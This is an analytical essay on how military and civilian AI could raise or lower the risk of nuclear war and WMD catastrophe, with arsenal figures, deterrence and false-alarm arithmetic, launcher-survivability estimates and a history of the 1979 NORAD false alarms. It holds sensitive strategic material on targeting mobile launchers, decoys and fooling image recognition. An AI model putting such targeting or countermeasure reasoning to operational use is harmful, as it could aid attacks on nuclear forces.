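# AI, weapons of mass destruction and misinformation in a world of religious and nuclear conflict: the risks and the proposals for governing them

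## Nuclear arsenals, religious conflict and the places where AI enters

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Nine states hold nuclear weapons, and some of them are in long, violent disputes in which religion plays a part. Their armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence (AI), and the public can now use AI systems that explain technical subjects and produce realistic images and video. Researchers, officers and diplomats disagree about how, and how much, this makes a catastrophe with such weapons more likely.

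Some weapons of mass destruction are much harder to get than others. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that only two isotopes will do for the core, so inspectors can concentrate on accounting for the material. The other weapons don't depend on so few materials. Nerve agents such as sarin are made from chemicals that often have civilian uses. A biological weapon starts from a pathogen, which multiplies and may spread far beyond where it was released. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material, usually with ordinary explosives, and tend to cause more contamination than death.

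### The arsenals

In its yearly count, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026 (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) breaks the figures down by country.

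| State | Deployed | Usable stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

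The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The estimated number of usable warheads rose by roughly 130 in a year, partly because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate for Russia. These numbers are getting harder to check. Britain stopped publishing its warhead numbers in 2021, France announced in March 2026 that it would do the same, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

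India, Pakistan and Israel are the nuclear states whose conflicts have the clearest religious element. Together they hold about 450 usable warheads, under 5 per cent of the world's stock. Iran has none. The largest arsenals belong to rivals whose disputes have little to do with religion.

### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the chain of sensors, networks, procedures and people between a missile launch and the response to it. AI could be used at nearly every link. In another essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rates the risk differently at each link.

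The chain begins with early warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile, radars track it, and analysts judge whether it is an attack. Russia and the United States want two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack before they authorise retaliation. China appears to be building a similar system. According to a US defence department assessment cited by Kristensen and Korda, its satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, but a missile fired between India and Pakistan takes only minutes. A state that wants to launch on warning, which means firing after it detects an attack but before the missiles land, has to do everything else in the time left after the alert.

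Software already processes much of the American sensor data. AI could combine those data with records of earlier launches and with intelligence on how ready an enemy's forces are. Long thinks the added risk of a false alarm is modest compared with that of the existing semi-automated system. Other participants in the roundtable he wrote for, however, thought that using AI to merge warning data might make accidental error more likely.

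Officers then brief the leader. An American president has the Black Book, a binder of reference material for urgent nuclear decisions. Long imagines changing it one step at a time. The same pages are put on a tablet, and links to databases are added. The software is then allowed to offer information that the president seems to want but has not asked for, and finally to recommend courses of action, with pros and cons. No single step looks outrageous, but the last one gives an AI adviser a role in a nuclear decision. Such an adviser is a decision-support system, which is software that gathers information, ranks threats or proposes options to a human who decides. The best-known hazard of these systems is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

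Most planning happens long before a crisis. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already uses machine learning to sort satellite images because there are far too many for people to review. Much American targeting, including nuclear targeting, is based on those images. Long sees little danger in this and some benefit, since better analysis might prevent errors like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. AI could also draft new attack options during a crisis when no existing plan fits. That would give leaders more choices sooner, but it may not help a leader who is short of time.

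The launch order travels as a coded message, by landline or radio. AI could find a working path for it after an attack had damaged the network, a use Long considers low in risk. He is much warier of a system that redirects missiles to new targets by itself when others fail at launch. The most extreme case is a system that needs no leader to order a launch. The Soviet Union built something close to this, called Perimetr. Once someone had activated it and certain conditions held, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Long's explanation is that Soviet rulers had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers enough to delegate the decision, and a ruler in the same position today might find AI tempting.

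Maintenance, logistics and training support the whole chain. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI's main nuclear role so far is in this kind of support work, rather than in launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. Secrecy prevents them from confirming this, and the satellite images suggest that what counts as "targeting" is not clearly defined.

The usual safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot act until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", the system acts unless a person stops it. Neither arrangement guarantees that the person has time to think. One roundtable participant argued that slowness is itself a protection because it leaves time for diplomacy.

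### Nuclear diplomacy in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries signed it in 2010. It limited each to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles, submarines and aircraft, according to the German broadcaster DW. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits informally for another year and that Washington never formally replied. American officials objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China answered that the United States and Russia must first cut their larger arsenals. Russia says it will observe the old limits for as long as the United States does.

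For the first time since the early 1970s, the two countries have neither binding limits nor talks on a successor treaty, as Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) pointed out shortly before the expiry. They have also lost a means of verification, or checking that the other side complies. The treaty obliged each side to declare its deployed forces, and Kristensen and Korda now lack those figures.

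Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers commit to pursuing disarmament, and members get access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Members review the treaty every five years, and on 22 May 2026 their conference in New York ended without consensus for the third time in a row.

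*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes much of the conference's failure to a sentence saying that Iran can "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused it and objected that negotiators had cut an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. A Middle Eastern dispute had also caused the 2015 conference to fail. Negotiators in 2026 also dropped a reference to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, which was in the first draft but not the fourth revision (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The milder provisions that remained included talks on the risks and benefits of new technologies and confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notices, which reduce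 misunderstanding without limiting anyone's arsenal.

Since then Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin have met in Shenzhen, on 19 November 2026, and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Officials had expected little, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), and the joint statement set out no steps towards limits. There was one hint of movement in Xi's published remarks, which did not repeat China's old condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) pointed out. In an editorial for the association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball called the summit a missed opportunity and observed that the five recognised nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without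 tangible results on disarmament.

### Where religion comes in

Religion is part of how some of these rivals define themselves. The partition of British India in 1947 drew the border between India and Pakistan largely by religious majority. Both countries claim Kashmir, which has a Muslim majority, and they fought again in May 2025. Israel defines itself as a Jewish state. Iran has been an Islamic republic under Shia clerics since 1979, and its leaders reject Israel's legitimacy.

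Religion only partly explains these conflicts. Iran was just as Muslim before the 1979 revolution, yet the Shah's government sold Israel oil and cooperated with it on security. The revolution changed Iran's rulers and their aims in the region, and Iran's nuclear programme was central to the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. The Kashmir dispute is about territory and river water as well as identity. India is increasingly designing its long-range missiles to reach China, according to SIPRI, for reasons of security and power. Religion can still make a dispute harder to settle, because land that both sides hold sacred is hard to divide.

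Religious conflict also gives people who want a fight a way to provoke one. An attack on pilgrims or the desecration of a shrine, real or invented, angers people who don't follow border disputes. In *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*, Wilfred Wan notes the wave of AI-generated content during the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan. He cites an analysis by Nabiya Khan, Kaushik Raj and Zenith Khan, which found that such campaigns aim to push both governments towards more belligerent positions.

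Religious belief has led some violent groups to seek mass-casualty weapons. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda also sought such weapons, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. These groups are rare even among those that kill in the name of religion, and none has obtained a nuclear weapon.

### Two views of the danger

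One view, which might be called the old-dangers view, is that the risk lies mainly in existing hatreds and arsenals, which AI makes harder to manage. The evidence for this view is strong. More than 2,000 warheads would be on high alert even without machine learning, and the conferences and treaties of 2026 failed over Iran, China and Ukraine. Matt Korda, in SIPRI's announcement of its yearbook, warns against assuming that leaders in increasingly authoritarian nuclear states will receive accurate information in a crisis or act rationally on it. Panda similarly argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis grew more out of misperception, poor communication and organisational habits than out of the bomb itself. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that armed forces absorb AI slowly, and that its military effects depend more on how organisations use it than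 on what any one model can do.

According to the new-dangers view, the risk comes from weapons and falsehoods that AI makes possible. The best support for this view comes from Wan, who directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction and draws on recent wars. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields across Russia with drones, probably trained with AI, and by Wan's figure damaged more than 40 strategic bombers. (Kristensen and Korda count about 60 nuclear-capable aircraft remaining, down from 67, which implies a smaller lasting loss.) A cheap conventional weapon had reached part of a nuclear force. Wan argues that if Moscow had seen the attack as a Western attempt to disarm it, the war might have crossed into nuclear use and broken the nuclear taboo, the norm against using these weapons that has held since 1945. He expects conflicts to escalate faster and less predictably when drones,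 cyberattacks, satellites and disinformation are all involved, because states have little shared experience of where the limits lie.

Someone can hold both views at once, and Wan partly does, since he also blames rising tensions and nuclear threats. But the views lead to different priorities. Someone who thinks nearly all of the danger would remain without AI will put effort into arms control and crisis hotlines, while someone who thinks much less would remain will want limits on the AI systems themselves.

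### Four routes to catastrophe

AI might contribute to a mistaken decision that leads to war, even if no one wants one. A warning system could raise a false alarm, or a decision-support system could give bad advice with high confidence, and people with only minutes to decide could act on it.

AI might also change the military balance. A nuclear state deters a disarming attack with its second-strike force, the weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike and could retaliate. Submarines and mobile launchers serve this purpose because they are hard to find, but AI could make them easier to find. Their owner would then have a reason to fire early rather than lose them, which would end crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Fear of such a capability could do the same harm before anyone had built it. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets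 without further human action once activated, add to the worry if they become cheap enough to send against nuclear bases in large numbers.

Wider access to weapons is a separate concern because it need not involve a nuclear state. A small group might get knowledge it lacks from a large language model, an AI system trained on text that answers questions, reasons in words and can act through software. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more capable AI makes a person of doing a harmful task. Long expects little uplift for nuclear weapons, because AI speeds up bomb design mainly for states that already have extensive test data, and a new entrant would still need the uranium or plutonium. The concern is therefore mostly about biological and chemical weapons.

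False information can influence people who already have the weapons. A deepfake (realistic audio, images or video of an event that did not happen) could reach a leader directly, as a forged order or a forged enemy announcement, or indirectly, through the public. If a convincing fake video of a burning shrine were released while two armies were already exchanging fire, crowds might demand revenge before anyone had established that the video was false.

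## What deterrence theory predicts when AI is added

Deterrence theory predicts that nuclear rivals will hold back as long as both have second-strike forces and crisis stability lasts. In their introduction to a roundtable on new military technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argue that such technologies put this stability in doubt. The theory is about governments with cities to lose, so it is of little use for predicting what a sect or terrorist cell with none will do.

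Suppose a government expects a harm of F if it fires first and a harm of W if it waits and the enemy then attacks. If it waits and no attack comes, it suffers no harm. A government that minimised expected harm would fire first only if it thought the chance of an attack was above F ÷ W. When both sides' weapons would survive a first strike, firing first gains very little. F might be 95 and W 100, so the government would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack. If the weapons are vulnerable, F might be 60, which lowers the threshold to 60 per cent. The numbers are invented and no real leader calculates like this, but the example shows how AI could do harm by raising a leader's estimate of the chance of attack or by lowering the threshold.

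Neither requires letting a machine decide whether to launch. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, knows of no serious proposal to do that (Lin (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to delegate the decision, partly because there is so little data to train such a system on. Threatening automatic retaliation to frighten an enemy is a separate issue from delegating the decision.

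### What an alarm means

Warning systems look for something extremely rare, which makes their alarms hard to interpret. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is genuine from three numbers: how likely an attack was beforehand, how often the system detects a real one, and how often it sounds when nothing has happened. The real values are secret or unknown, so take invented ones. On an ordinary day the chance of attack is 1 in a million. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks. On a day without an attack it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, which works out at one roughly every 27 years. When an alarm sounds:

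chance of attack = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.01

So even with this very good system, about 99 out of 100 alarms are false. Over a million such days, there would be about one attack and 100 false alarms.

Now put the same system in the middle of a war, when leaders have come to think that the chance of a nuclear attack today is 1 in 1,000. A million days like that would bring 990 detected attacks and still only about 100 false alarms. The leaders should be 91 per cent sure that the alarm is real, although the sensors are no better than before. (Had they started from about 1 in 10,000, it would be a coin toss.)

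False information therefore matters in a crisis even if it never touches a warning system. If the danger has risen to 1 in 1,000, leaders are right to be 91 per cent sure of an attack. If a forged broadcast has raised only their estimate, and the true chance is still 1 in a million, they will be just as sure when the probability of a real attack is 1 per cent. Old hatred can distort their estimate as a deepfake can, with the same effect in the formula.

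False alarms probably also become more common in a crisis, because moving forces give sensors more to misread. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold, to 1 in 1,000 a day, the leaders should be only 50 per cent sure that an alarm is real. Leaders who don't adjust for this will overestimate the danger.

The standard protection against false alarms is a second, independent kind of sensor. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) explains that American doctrine requires confirmation from this second sensor before a president may launch land-based missiles under attack. Fetter and Sankaran are not sure that Russian doctrine does. In the invented example, two sensors that err independently would both give a false alarm on only one day in 100 million, so a double alarm on an ordinary day would be a real attack 99 per cent of the time.

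That changes if a single AI model reads both streams of data. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's false alarms now come from a fault in the model that sets off both alarms at once. False double alarms would occur on about one day in 100,000, and only 9 per cent of double alarms would come from a real attack. The officers on duty would still see two confirmations. Lin describes a real case from 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American warning computer. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the simulated attack to be real, because a realistic tape reproduces exactly what the sensors would show. Recognising the error required someone who could look beyond the sensor data.

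A better AI model could make false alarms in early warning much rarer. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 a day, one would come about every 270 years, compared with every 27 years at 1 in 10,000. But it would be hard to confirm that a model is this good. It would have to run for about 82 years without a false alarm before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that its rate was below even 1 in 10,000 a day. Simulated attacks can make up for some of the missing experience, but only for errors that the designers have thought of. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report common concern about the lack of data from real nuclear crises. They also expect that governments' fear of missing an attack will push them towards more automation. Tuning a detector to miss fewer attacks usually makes it raise more false alarms.

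### Minutes gained and minutes lost

The flight time of the missiles limits how long a leader has to decide, and AI cannot lengthen it. Fetter and Sankaran analyze a hypothetical Russian attack on the American missile base at Minot, North Dakota. To launch all its land-based missiles in time, the United States needs the president's order at least nine minutes before impact. With ordinary warheads, the president has about 14 minutes to decide after radar confirms the attack. Hypersonic gliders fly lower, so radar detects them later and the president has only about two minutes. The United States could recover the time by accepting two kinds of infrared satellite detection in place of radar, but then both checks would rely on the same type of sensor. Fetter and Sankaran are not very alarmed, since Russia would need hundreds of gliders to threaten the 400 American silos.

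AI can shorten the analysis that comes before the decision. Su and colleagues accept that faster processing could give leaders more time to respond. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI worry in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that fast AI-driven warfare will instead leave decision makers less time and lead them to overreact. Both could be right. A leader might gain two minutes to judge a missile alarm but lose days in the preceding conventional war, because both armies were finding and hitting targets faster than diplomats could meet.

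A rival cannot see whether a government will use the minutes AI saves to deliberate or to strike earlier. It has to allow for an earlier strike, so it shortens its own procedures, and the first government notices and may do the same. Both could end up with less time than they had at the start, although each adopted AI to gain time.

This argument is weakest in assuming that both sides have to hurry. A government whose weapons would survive an attack can wait to see whether a warning is followed by explosions. Chernavskikh and Palayer therefore see more danger for Russia and the United States, which keep missiles ready to launch on warning, than for France, which has no such policy, or for China and India, which typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Lin similarly argues that a country that scrapped its silo-based missiles would no longer have to decide whether to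 launch them on a doubtful alarm, whatever software it used.

India and Pakistan are a harder case because they are so close together. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which Su and colleagues describe as having AI-based guidance and target recognition. One hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to automate its response. But even if software analysed the radar data instantly, leaders would still have less than a minute, hardly enough to reach a prime minister by telephone. Giving them more time would require other measures, such as weapons that could survive an attack that leaders had misjudged, or an agreement not to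 fire such missiles near command centres.

### Whether enough weapons would survive

The threshold for firing first depends on how many enemy weapons would survive a first strike. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of destroying each of an enemy's mobile launchers, regardless of what happens to the others. The average number of survivors is then the number of launchers times the chance that each survives. The chance that none survives is the chance of destroying one, raised to the power of the number of launchers.

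| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Average survivors of 20 | Chance that none of 20 survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.02 | 98% |

If an attacker can destroy each of 100 launchers with 90 per cent reliability, at least one is almost certain to survive and retaliate. If better tracking raises that reliability to 99 per cent, the chance that none survives rises to 37 per cent. The attacker still faces a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives, and one launcher can destroy a city. Missile defences might stop a lone survivor, which is why defences that could never cope with a full attack still worry the other side. Small forces are much more vulnerable, because an attacker facing 20 launchers needs only 95 per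 cent reliability to have about the same chance of destroying them all.

Assuming that each launcher's survival is independent understates the attacker's risk of facing many survivors. One tracking system would probably be used against every launcher, so a trick that fools it once may fool it everywhere. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that an enemy with 100 launchers has such a trick and saves half of them, an attacker whose system is nominally 99 per cent effective runs a 10 per cent risk of facing about 50 surviving launchers. That risk deters an attack, although shared failure makes a warning system more dangerous.

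To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to find it, recognise it, keep track of it and hit it. If each step works 97 per cent of the time, the whole sequence works 89 per cent of the time, so 11 or 12 of every 100 launchers survive.

Finding them is getting easier. Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions hold over land about 30 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that each extra satellite for a military radar network would cost about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. They cover far less ground, and continuous coverage would take hundreds or thousands of them, but the price would no longer be absurd.

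Image recognition has the same problem with false alarms as early warning. According to Fetter and Sankaran, software that mistook other vehicles for launchers only 0.01 per cent of the time could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one if there were a million ordinary vehicles for each launcher. They also describe an experimental US Air Force program that was right 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent success. Its developers had trained it on a single missile seen at an angle, then tested it on several seen from almost overhead. This test became public in 2021, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. Fetter and Sankaran also doubted, based on a 2020 study, that deep learning could keep advancing at an affordable cost, and those doubts look much less convincing now.

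Their argument about countermeasures has held up better because it depends less on how good the software is. The Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile hidden in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary lorry, which sharper images would not have exposed. Researchers have made images that fool one recognition system and then fool others too, without access to the code. A country can also keep its best disguises hidden until a war, so an attacker can't test its software against them beforehand. In the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missile defences needed 11 software changes before they worked against Iraqi missiles that were breaking up by accident, and a country planning a nuclear first strike could not count on that many attempts.

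An attacker that finds a mobile launcher must still hit it. Long-range missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, during which the launcher can move, and their warheads currently cannot change course once released. The attacker could bombard everywhere the launcher might have gone, which Fetter and Sankaran estimate would take up to a dozen warheads if the launcher is confined to one road and at least several dozen if it can use several roads or leave them. At 36 warheads each, 100 launchers would take 3,600, about the whole usable American stockpile. With new missiles that receive updates in flight, the attacker would need fewer warheads, but the defender could try to jam or falsify the updates.

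Submarines are even harder to find. American ones can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while keeping Russia within range of their missiles. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that scanning that area once a day would take 10,000 drones in constant flight, even if each carried a magnetic sensor that could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away. A submarine moving at a slow five knots would travel about 220 kilometres between scans. It is more realistic to place sensors in a narrow passage such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, which would be worse for China than for the United States. Su and colleagues mention Australian, British and American work on AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines. They also cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, which argues for road-mobile missiles as insurance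 in case American submarines become easier to find.

Most specialists who have looked at these details think large arsenals are safe for now. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017) warned that new military technologies could end mutual assured destruction (MAD). But in *The end of MAD?*, the introduction to a set of studies on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence, Glaser (2025) judged American prospects of limiting the damage from retaliation to be "poor and declining". Chernavskikh and Palayer also expect key parts of advanced states' forces to stay survivable in the near term, but think smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

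The main dissent concerns what AI might do to research. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undermine assured retaliation. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* sets out an earlier step in the reasoning, that AI-assisted research could make it practical to develop the means to destroy nearly all of an enemy's silos, launchers and submarines together. If so, studies of today's sensors would not show whether those forces could survive, because the attacker would have better sensors, drones and interceptors all at once. The two guests in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) think AI probably will not end deterrence, though they agree that a state which escaped retaliation would have an unrivalled ability to coerce others. The outcome depends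 largely on whether the leading state could build and deploy the equipment before its rivals adapted. Rivals could see the factories needed to build ten thousand drones, and the defender would need only a few weapons to get through.

Even without tracking launchers continuously, satellites may show that an enemy is about to disperse its forces, and an attacker may see a last chance to hit them in their bases. That matters for Pakistan, which has no deployed warheads by SIPRI's count and would have to bring them out in a crisis. Governments that fear their missiles are vulnerable may also build more silos or adopt launch on warning, which Su and colleagues call destabilising. Launch on warning protects the missiles but makes a false alarm more dangerous. Washington has said that China may be moving towards it, and some analysts say the same of India, but Su and colleagues note that nobody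 has directly linked either effort to AI.

### Conventional attacks on nuclear systems

A war might also go nuclear because conventional weapons hit systems that nuclear forces need. Many satellites, radars, bases and command links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. AI makes conventional attacks on them cheaper or more effective, so an army has more reason to attack them. The victim loses part of its nuclear deterrent and cannot tell whether the attacker intended this. It may conclude that a disarming strike has begun and launch its nuclear weapons before it loses the ability to do so.

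Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also support nuclear forces, their owner may see a strategic threat, even though no AI is part of a nuclear command system. Fetter and Sankaran give two examples from a possible war over Taiwan. Chinese leaders might see American strikes on their regional missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, as the start of a disarming attack. If China struck American warning satellites to weaken regional missile defence, American leaders might think it was trying to blind them before a nuclear attack.

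Countries without nuclear weapons can take this route. Ukraine's AI-guided drones have damaged Russian bombers, early-warning radars and warning aircraft, according to Su and colleagues. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 includes drone attacks among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer connect this with Russian concern about drone incursions.

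Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response, and this is the best evidence against the argument. Losing some bombers and radars does little to weaken a country with thousands of warheads, most of them on missiles that the drones never reached. Silos and submarines are still beyond the reach of cheap drones. But one war is a small sample, and this one involved the world's largest arsenal. A similar raid on a force the size of Pakistan's would destroy a larger share of it and leave its commanders less time to work out what was happening.

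Cyberattacks add to the danger because a single intrusion might disable several types of nuclear force at once. In the 1990s the US Department of Defense found an electronic back door through which outsiders could have sent launch orders to its missile submarines. Fetter and Sankaran nonetheless doubt that cyberattacks would tempt a government to start a nuclear war, since it could not reliably test them on the enemy's systems beforehand. They worry more that a government that finds spies inside its command network could mistake the intrusion for preparation for a first strike, even if the spies are only collecting information. An attacker might also openly disable one system and threaten to disable the rest, which works as blackmail even if the attacker is bluffing.

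### How AI could lower the risk

In each of these arguments, AI could also have the opposite effect. Suppose that, after the wartime alarm that left leaders 91 per cent sure of an attack, an AI system searches intelligence for preparations that would accompany a real one, such as submarines leaving port or bombers dispersing. It finds such signs before 90 per cent of real attacks and falsely reports them on 5 per cent of other days. If it finds none this time, the chance that the alarm is real falls from 91 to about 51 per cent, which could be enough to make a leader wait. The benefit depends on the new evidence being independent of the sensors that raised the alarm, and a surprise attack designed to show no preparations would defeat the search.

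AI could also help resolve conflicting signals faster, as Lin suggests. A leader who learns in three minutes instead of eight that the radar does not confirm the satellite warning has five fewer minutes in which to make a terrible mistake.

Better-protected satellites would reduce the pressure to act early. Fetter and Sankaran favour replacing a few large warning and communication satellites with big constellations of small ones. With 30,000 in low orbit, about two dozen would be high above the horizon from any point on Earth, and an enemy could not cut off a country's warning or communications by shooting down a handful. A president who is confident that an order will still get through in an hour does not have to give it now. The same satellites, with AI to sort the images, would also make it easier to count a rival's weapons and check compliance with a treaty, so governments would have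 less reason to assume the worst and build more weapons.

AI can hide launchers as well as find them. Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to produce decoy radio transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, with hundreds of cheap transmitters for each genuine one. In the earlier example, adding 400 convincing decoys to the 100 launchers would present an attacker with 500 apparent targets. If the attacker had enough warheads for 200 of them, about 60 real launchers would survive even if it destroyed 99 per cent of what it aimed at. Hiding launchers may well be cheaper than finding them, which would make AI stabilising on balance for any country able to afford the decoys.

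Many uses are much less dramatic. Lin gives the example of predictive maintenance, where software estimates when a part will fail so that crews can replace it just beforehand. Fewer breakdowns should mean fewer accidents, and if the software is wrong, crews will usually just have replaced a part unnecessarily. The United States already uses AI to help model the safety and reliability of its stockpile, according to Su and colleagues. AI could also help to keep weapons away from the wrong people. American rules require continuous checks on everyone who works with nuclear weapons, including checks for debt, drug use and mental health problems. Software could flag worrying changes for a human reviewer, and recognise people at the door by the way they walk.

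A leader who sees only a choice between massive retaliation and doing nothing may choose retaliation. AI planning tools could add a conventional response, a limited one, or a way to move forces to safety while the facts become clearer. But a menu of small nuclear strikes could make nuclear use easier to contemplate, so more options lower the risk only if some of the new ones are not nuclear.

Lin considers a use of AI less risky if mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, they can check it against a known right answer, and the rest of the system still works when the AI fails. Maintenance meets most of these conditions, but advice on an enemy's intentions during a missile alarm meets almost none, because there is no time to review it and nobody knows the right answer until afterwards. The benefits of AI are therefore most secure in peacetime work, while the largest possible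 benefits and harms both come in a crisis.

A sceptic can fairly add that rivals will not be reassured. A radar satellite that verifies a treaty can also find targets, and the country below cannot tell which it is doing on a given day. A government might also respond to greater safety by taking more risk, for example by trusting its improved warning system enough to put more missiles on alert.

### Why theory cannot give the size of the effect

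If everything else stays the same, these models can show the direction of a change's effect but not its size, and AI changes several things at once. For example, the yearly risk that a false alarm leads to war equals the number of false alarms a year times the chance that a leader acts on one. AI might cut false alarms to a tenth, but its good record might also make leaders more willing to believe those that remain. If leaders became twice as likely to act on an alarm, the risk would fall by four-fifths. If they became ten times as likely, it would stay the same, and if they became a hundred times as likely, it would rise tenfold.

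Deterrence theory cannot establish which of these is closest to the truth. The answer depends on how warning systems fail in practice and how far people under pressure trust a machine, and neither can be deduced from the two sides' incentives.

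## False alarms and failures of automated systems since 1979

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, held 3,703 routine conferences about missile warnings in 1979 and the first half of 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, counted another 147 that officers called because a detection might mean a threat to the continent. They went on only four times to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They never reached the final level, which includes the president.

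### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The first of the four came on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine. The high-confidence reading put the impact 150 nautical miles off the coast. Odom (1979), a White House military aide who was on the 4 a.m. call, wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer should technically have started an emergency call with the defence secretary and the national security adviser. The officers considered starting that call but did not.

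On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, NORAD was testing software on its live computers when a simulated attack somehow passed into the regular warning display. Engineers could not reproduce the failure. People usually blame the false alarm on a training tape that someone loaded by mistake.

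The false data, which showed 1,400 missiles by the National Security Archive's count, ran for about three minutes. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no missiles. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) relays Defence Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter that officers had noticed inconsistencies within a minute and ruled out an attack in under six. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time taken to rule out an attack at eight minutes.

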